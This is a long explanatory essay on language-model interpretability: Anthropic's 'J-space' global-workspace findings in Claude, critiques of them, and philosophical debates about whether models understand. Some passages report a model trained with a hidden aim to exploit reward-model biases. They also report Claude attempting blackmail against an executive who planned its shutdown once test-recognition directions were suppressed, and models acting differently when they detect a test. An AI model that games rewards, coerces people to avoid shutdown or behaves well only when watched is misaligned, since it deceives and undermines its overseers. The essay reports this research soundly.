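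The researchers call the tasks Claude can still do without the J-space "automatic", by analogy with things people do without concentrating. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. But Claude did much worse on a test of trivia questions without it, so the division between the two kinds of task is less clear than the summary suggests.

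Suppressing part of the J-space also changed how Claude described experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Claude normally used language about thinking and feeling. Under suppression, it still wrote fluently but sounded more detached and mechanical. The same happened when it described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, and Claude's descriptions of itself need not draw on any experience of its own.

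### The role player before and after training

The role-player metaphor implies that a model has no fixed character. Gurnee and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, which was trained only to predict text. The base model already had a J-space, but its contents didn't favour any one character's point of view.

In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. While the finished model was still processing this message, its J-space contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's contained "pain", "now" and "feels", which fit the user's sentence. When users mentioned a death in passing, both models produced sympathetic replies, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" tended to appear in the base model's J-space only once it began its reply. Training had apparently made the assistant's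 reactions start earlier, during the user's turn.

The researchers also asked the finished model to play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. As its turn began, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high in its J-space. They didn't when it played its usual part as Claude, and they never did in the base model. The base model therefore fits the role-player metaphor well. The finished model is more like an actor who has a usual part and still has detectable reactions to other parts. However, developers often train assistants to add disclaimers to fiction, so the words may reflect that habit rather than a character behind the role. The researchers didn't test whether removing these words changes how the model plays a part.

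Other researchers at Anthropic had trained a model to have a hidden aim. The aim was to please reward models, the programs that score answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, whatever the subject. When asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features changed the answer to vegetables, which is causal evidence that they influenced it.

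This aim influenced the output even when the prompt was unrelated to it, which the metaphor doesn't predict. But the features received direct input from the labels that mark the user's and the assistant's turns, so the aim seems to belong to the assistant character. The study doesn't show that it would persist in text without an assistant.

### The dispute over the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as incomplete. It can identify only concepts expressed by a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could stand for a fact about spiders or for three unrelated ideas. The researchers cannot make sense of some lists.

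The paper also doesn't claim that Claude has a full copy of the brain's workspace. The brain keeps information active through loops between regions, which a transformer lacks while it computes a token. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

Anthropic invited comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They think being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace, so a machine could in principle be conscious. They conclude that Claude has many of the features that would point to some degree of consciousness if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information.

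In the first version of their comments, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the paper by Gurnee and colleagues didn't show ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing change that occurs in the brain when information becomes conscious. Gurnee's team then ran an experiment in which they replaced the vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model, it was usually close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed this result but still consider ignition not fully demonstrated.

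The J-space holds about 25 active words at a time, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But many of those words overlap in meaning. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

According to Dehaene and Naccache, the larger differences are that Claude has no body, has no lasting memory of its conversations, and is inactive when it isn't processing text. They think it probably also lacks any sense of being the same self over time.

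The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the link to consciousness. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), he argues that the researchers reduced the theory to whatever a system can report. Scientists also use reports to judge whether someone is conscious of something, so the prediction and the evidence come from the same source. They can never conflict, which means no experiment could refute the theory.

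This objection is strong against treating the J-space as a measure of consciousness, but much weaker against the finding that the model reasons with these directions. The swap from "spider" to "ant" could have failed, and some swaps did. In the Spanish passage, the information that guided Claude's writing was also separate from the information that guided its report.

Hoel also questions whether other models have a workspace. In Sonnet 4.5, the word directions form three distinct blocks of layers, with the workspace in the middle. Someone else's early analysis of open models found no such clear division. Gurnee and colleagues report that the transitions are more gradual in some models and admit that they chose where the workspace ends "somewhat post-hoc".

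Anthropic also invited Neel Nanda to comment. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he says he is convinced that models store intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space" and that the lens gives an approximate view of it, but he doesn't take a strong position on whether this resembles the brain's workspace.

He is more cautious about experiments in which the model writes long replies. In one, Claude read emails that gave it material to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but it attempted it in 13 when the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". They conclude that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising a test. Nanda points out that the change may also have stopped the model from writing that it was in a test, and that what a model writes affects what it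 does next.

Nanda and two colleagues tried to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens averaged over 25 prompts. They reproduced several results, including those on multilingual prompts, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda says this may be because they made errors or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. The questions may have been too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The independent evidence that models reason through unwritten steps in the J-space is therefore weaker than Anthropic's evidence about Claude.

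The same group also found, in a result the original paper had not reported, that Qwen's J-space often contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" when the model read ambiguous sentences. Before steering, the model recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". When the researchers steered it away from these tokens, it instead praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. Nanda calls the result preliminary.

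## When internal structure counts as understanding

Researchers can change Claude's answer about how many legs a web-spinning animal has from eight to six by swapping "spider" for "ant" in its activations. People who accept this result can still disagree about whether Claude understands the question, because they may mean different things by "understand". There are two well-known arguments that no such result could be enough to show understanding, one about what computer programs can do and the other about what a system can learn from text.

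### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could work out that he didn't eat it, because it stored a description of what people normally do in restaurants. Some researchers believed that these programs literally understood the stories.

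Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with rules written in English. People outside pass him a story and some questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to work out which symbols to hand back, recognising the symbols only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's.

Searle argues that because he carries out every step of the program and still understands no Chinese, running a program can't be enough for understanding. Block's argument about the conversation machine depends on how that machine produces its replies, but Searle's is meant to cover every program. With enough time, a person could run a transformer by multiplying numbers on paper, so finding a world model in it would not change Searle's conclusion.

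Critics reply that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that the person doing a calculation must know about everything it contains. Someone who had never heard of Othello could run Othello-GPT by hand and see only millions of numbers. Yet if researchers changed the numbers that encode one square, the predicted moves would change to fit the altered board. So the person's ignorance doesn't show that the calculation lacks a representation of the board.

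Searle would say that the numbers stand for a board only in the minds of the researchers. He points out that an observer could also describe a stomach as processing information, and nobody thinks that stomachs understand anything. This is a fair challenge, and answering it requires a way to tell real representations from states that people merely choose to describe as representations.

Searle's own position is hard to test. He applies the argument even to a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, because a man could do the same job by opening and closing valves in water pipes. In his view, the simulation lacks the brain's causal power to produce mental states. He doesn't say which physical properties give the brain this power, and he leaves open whether other materials could have it. Features and circuits belong to the formal description of a network, so no discovery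 about them could show him that the network has this power.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a narrower argument. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i). Here e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the purpose for which someone uses it. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. Someone who hears "Open the window!" has to realise that the speaker wants a particular window open, so the intent concerns something outside language.

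In their story, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one person's replies, and eventually it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk well. When the other person describes a new coconut catapult, its reply of "Cool idea, great job!" is good enough. Then she reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what any of the words refer to.

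Bender and Koller argue that understanding requires a link between words and something outside language. Text contains only the words, so a system that learns from text alone cannot learn the link, however much text it is trained on. Unlike Searle, they do not rule out in principle a program that understands. They accept that a system could learn some meaning if its training data also contained information about what the words refer to.

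Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus's replies will eventually reveal its lack of understanding, because people constantly say new things and it would need to memorise infinitely many replies. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, it continued, "You're not going to get away with this!" But a system can handle new inputs without memorising replies or understanding in their sense. Induction heads and the circuits for arithmetic give correct outputs for inputs that never occurred in training. Today's chat models can also give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so failure in conversation is no longer good evidence for the argument.

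Another of Bender and Koller's examples weakens the premise that text contains only form. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program, although it has never seen a program's output. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary. A model that predicts the next token has to predict the return value in each test, so ordinary training already rewards it for working out what the function does.

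### Three ways to connect words to the world

Bender and Koller argue that neural representations don't qualify as meanings because they lack interpretations, such as a way to test them for truth. Internal world models answer part of this argument. Othello-GPT's representation of the board has an interpretation, since researchers can compare each square with the real position. The network learned this representation from lists of moves alone, so a system can sometimes learn about a situation from records that never describe it.

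English is a harder case because the text rarely determines the situation as completely as a list of moves determines a board. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a capable system could still form hypotheses about what produced the text, much as scientists infer microscopic causes from observations. They cite an experiment on transformers trained on sequences from a process with hidden states. The transformers' activations encoded how probable each hidden state was.

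A representation with the right structure may still not refer to one particular thing. If someone played Othello on a mirror-image board with mirror-image labels, the list of moves would be identical. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone can't determine what a state refers to, and that a full theory has to add something, such as a causal connection.

Training on images supplies a more direct connection. Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from English text and from photographs, but never learns which text goes with which photograph. Such a model could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Many current models learn from images paired with text, so the octopus argument doesn't apply to them in its original form. Searle would still object. He considers a robot whose camera sends more Chinese symbols into the room, much as a photograph reaches a network as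 a list of numbers, and says that the man inside still understands nothing.

A third reply is that a model's words refer to things because human words do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace this idea to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. A name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that began when someone first gave it. People can therefore refer to someone they know almost nothing about, or have false beliefs about. If a language model belongs to the same chain, its words could refer in the same way.

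Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it isn't clear that a model can intend anything. Some philosophers reply that its training to reproduce human usage serves the same purpose as that intention, and others drop the requirement. A difficulty remains because models can also name things they have just made, such as part of a picture drawn with typed characters, and then there is no earlier human usage to inherit.

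The reply is a better argument for reference than for understanding. A photocopied page about the Space Needle also refers to the Space Needle, even though the photocopier understands nothing. The reply also makes the mechanism almost irrelevant, because a lookup table of human sentences would inherit reference too.

Other philosophers deny that meaning always requires reference. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists. On this view, the meaning comes from the phrase's connections to other concepts, and a model could learn those connections from text. Block helped develop this approach, but his version also required links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks.

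### When a state is a representation

Searle's stomach example shows why a correlation isn't enough. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that many philosophers accept: an internal state has to carry information about a thing, and the system has to use that information. They add that a representation must be able to be wrong. If a frog's nerve cell fires at flies and sometimes at bees, we could say that it correctly represents "fly or bee". To call its response to a bee a mistake, we need a reason to think the cell is supposed to detect flies. A common answer is that evolution kept the cell because it helped frogs catch flies. Training could play the same role in a network.

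Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient: the state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the behaviour. The information is

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If a disc in Othello is equally likely to be "mine" or "yours", the uncertainty is 1 bit. A reading that is right 99% of the time leaves 0.08 bits, so it carries 0.92 bits of information.

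Yetman illustrates the other conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk isn't using its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory, but it doesn't represent the ink when a traveller uses it to navigate, because nothing the traveller does depends on that information. Yetman doesn't require the navigation to succeed, so the map still represents the streets even if the traveller always holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost.

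The taxi transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan is a good test case because researchers have studied both its successes and its mistakes.

| Condition | Evidence from the taxi transformer |
|---|---|
| The state carries information | Researchers could read almost every intersection from the activations |
| The network uses it | Swapping one intersection's direction for another's usually changed the move to match |
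| It can be wrong | On some long rides, the strongest signal was for the wrong intersection |

Millière and Buckner, drawing on work by the philosopher Harding, describe a further check. If a wrong internal state caused an error, correcting the state should correct the output. Strengthening the signal for the taxi's true position made more rides succeed, so misrepresentation of that position was probably one cause of the failures.

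This also partly answers Searle's point about the stomach. Training shaped these directions because they helped to predict moves, and the network goes wrong in a predictable way when they have the wrong values. Describing them as intersections is therefore not simply the researchers' choice.

It is less clear whether the directions represent real street corners or only positions in a network of legal moves. No intervention can settle this, because a transformer trained on an imaginary city with the same layout would behave identically. A philosopher who thinks that what a representation refers to depends on what caused it could argue that the directions represent real corners, because the training routes came from a map of the real Manhattan.

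The same problem arises for language models. Training a model to predict the next token gives its internal states the function of helping with prediction, which needn't involve the world. According to Millière and Buckner, Mollo and Millière argue that later training on people's ratings can give states a function that does involve the world, because it favours states that help produce factually accurate answers. If so, a text-only model could represent the world, while a model trained on images might not. The argument depends on what raters reward, because training that favours answers people merely find convincing would give states a different function.

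### Three kinds of understanding

A system could represent the world without understanding it, as someone might know the date of every battle in a war without seeing how the battles were connected. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) defines understanding as grasping such connections and distinguishes three tiers of it.

A model has *conceptual understanding* when it connects the different ways one thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responds to names, descriptions and photographs of the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also cite a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to computer code that draws eyes.

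*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as Michael Jordan being a basketball player, and tracks changes. Othello-GPT's board seems to belong here, since the network computes who owns each disc as the game goes on.

*Principled understanding* replaces separate facts with a rule that connects them. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 is a clear case.

The evidence for the first tier is good, but one part of it is weak. Beckmann and Queloz connect Claude's claim to be the bridge to the idea that someone who has a concept can misapply it, but researchers caused that mistake by steering the model. An error during ordinary use, like the taxi transformer's, is better evidence that a feature can misrepresent something.

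Beckmann and Queloz stress that simple and sophisticated mechanisms run side by side in the same model, as they did when Claude named Austin and when it added 36 and 59. So they ask which mechanisms handle a given task rather than whether "the model" understands, which is too general a question. This matters for trust because a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it, and a shortcut may fail on the next question.

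In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) reaches a similar view of neural networks in general. In this account, a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to that thing, and supports reliable predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, and a system that only memorises has none. According to Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", networks often understand in this sense, but their understanding consists of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles.

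The definition applies to one property at a time, so it can describe mixed results. The transformer trained on planetary orbits might understand where a planet will go next, but it clearly didn't understand the force on the planet. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment because one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether they understand the world as a result.

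Bender and Koller use "understanding" to mean working out a speaker's purpose, so these accounts don't refute them. A model could represent how the parts of a catapult fit together and still fail to identify why someone is telling it about catapults. To show understanding in this sense, researchers would have to find a representation of the speaker's purpose and test whether the model uses it to interpret what the speaker says.

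### The case for starting with behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods are "too fragile" to show what a model believes, wants or intends. They criticise a common procedure in which researchers list the features of a belief and then look for an internal state that has them. One list requires the state to be usually accurate, to fit with the model's other beliefs, to work across subjects and to guide the output.

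Probes for truth show how hard it is to establish what a probe detects. Early probes trained on true and false statements failed when the statements contained "not". Later studies found directions that generalise better, and one found two directions, only one of which works regardless of negation. Even a probe that generalises well might detect something close to truth, such as what experts widely believe, rather than truth itself. Results also depend on the choice of labels, as the probes of Othello-GPT's discs showed.

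Friedman and Duede's main objection concerns the difference between belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide what the lawyer says and have to be fairly consistent. To tell them apart, one has to see what happens when the evidence or the stakes change, and existing probes are too coarse to do this.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about planned rhymes. After a model has settled on one rhyme, an alternative can still influence the line. Another philosopher took this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment involved in a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps a second open, and the finding is consistent with both interpretations.

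They therefore want researchers to start with behaviour and systematically vary conditions such as the prompt, the earlier conversation and the available tools. A good test is one that a system without the ability would almost certainly fail. In one study they recommend, researchers asked models for their opinions on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and checked whether the models made matching choices, such as reusable cutlery. After the models read about or debated the issue, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. This finding is useful whether or not the models have beliefs.

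The objection is strong against anyone who infers a belief from one successful probe, but weaker against interventions, which researchers can repeat across the same range of conversations. To distinguish belief from acceptance, they could raise the stakes and check whether an internal state changes along with the answer.

Judging understanding by behaviour alone also has problems. Block's machine, for example, would pass any conversational test of limited length, and Searle says that we would naturally credit a humanlike robot with a mind until we learned how it worked. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Text descriptions of Claude's activations sometimes suggested that it suspected a test when it never said so. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods, but they deny that these are the main way to assess understanding.

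Starting from behaviour doesn't have to lead to a cautious verdict either. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever argue that people are right to say that chatbots answer questions. On this view, answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so chatbots have those too, and we can know this without looking inside them.

### Accountability to other people

On another view, understanding a claim involves being answerable for it. Someone who cites a court decision should be able to say where they found it and withdraw the claim if the decision turns out not to exist. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly explains why a language model may lack this accountability, though without defining understanding this way. Training preserves patterns that recur across many texts, including the form of a citation, but not the link between a particular claim and the evidence for it. Better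 prediction can't restore that link, so a model can write a convincing reference without having relied on any source.

Whether language models are answerable depends on what "answerable" means. Beckmann and Queloz mention a weak version, which requires only that other people can judge whether someone has used a concept correctly. Language models plausibly meet this condition, since people correct them during and after training. A stronger version requires a speaker to take responsibility, for instance by keeping a commitment or making up for a mistake. A model whose parameters stay fixed may repeat an error in its next conversation, even after apologising for it.

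Internal evidence can't settle whether a model meets the stronger condition, because accountability is a relation between a speaker and other people. Two copies of a network could have identical activations while one gives advice for a company that is liable for errors and the other runs on a hobbyist's computer. Interpretability can show whether a model keeps track of its sources or represents a promise, but not whether anyone is entitled to hold the model to that promise.

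Friedman and Duede describe a related theory, mindshaping, in which people attribute beliefs to one another partly to influence behaviour. Telling someone "you believe in fairness" sets a standard that they may try to meet. If this is the purpose of such talk, it could be reasonable to attribute beliefs to a model that responds to social correction, whatever its mechanism. Friedman and Duede think the model would first have to learn the relevant human practices, and that researchers would have to study its behaviour to find out whether it had.

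People rely on one another's word largely because they can hold one another accountable, but understanding probably doesn't require accountability. The woman in Bender and Koller's story would still understand her old messages if everyone else vanished and nobody could hold her accountable. Someone who thinks accountability is necessary could reply that she learned English among people who corrected her, but this would show at most that learning to understand requires accountability.
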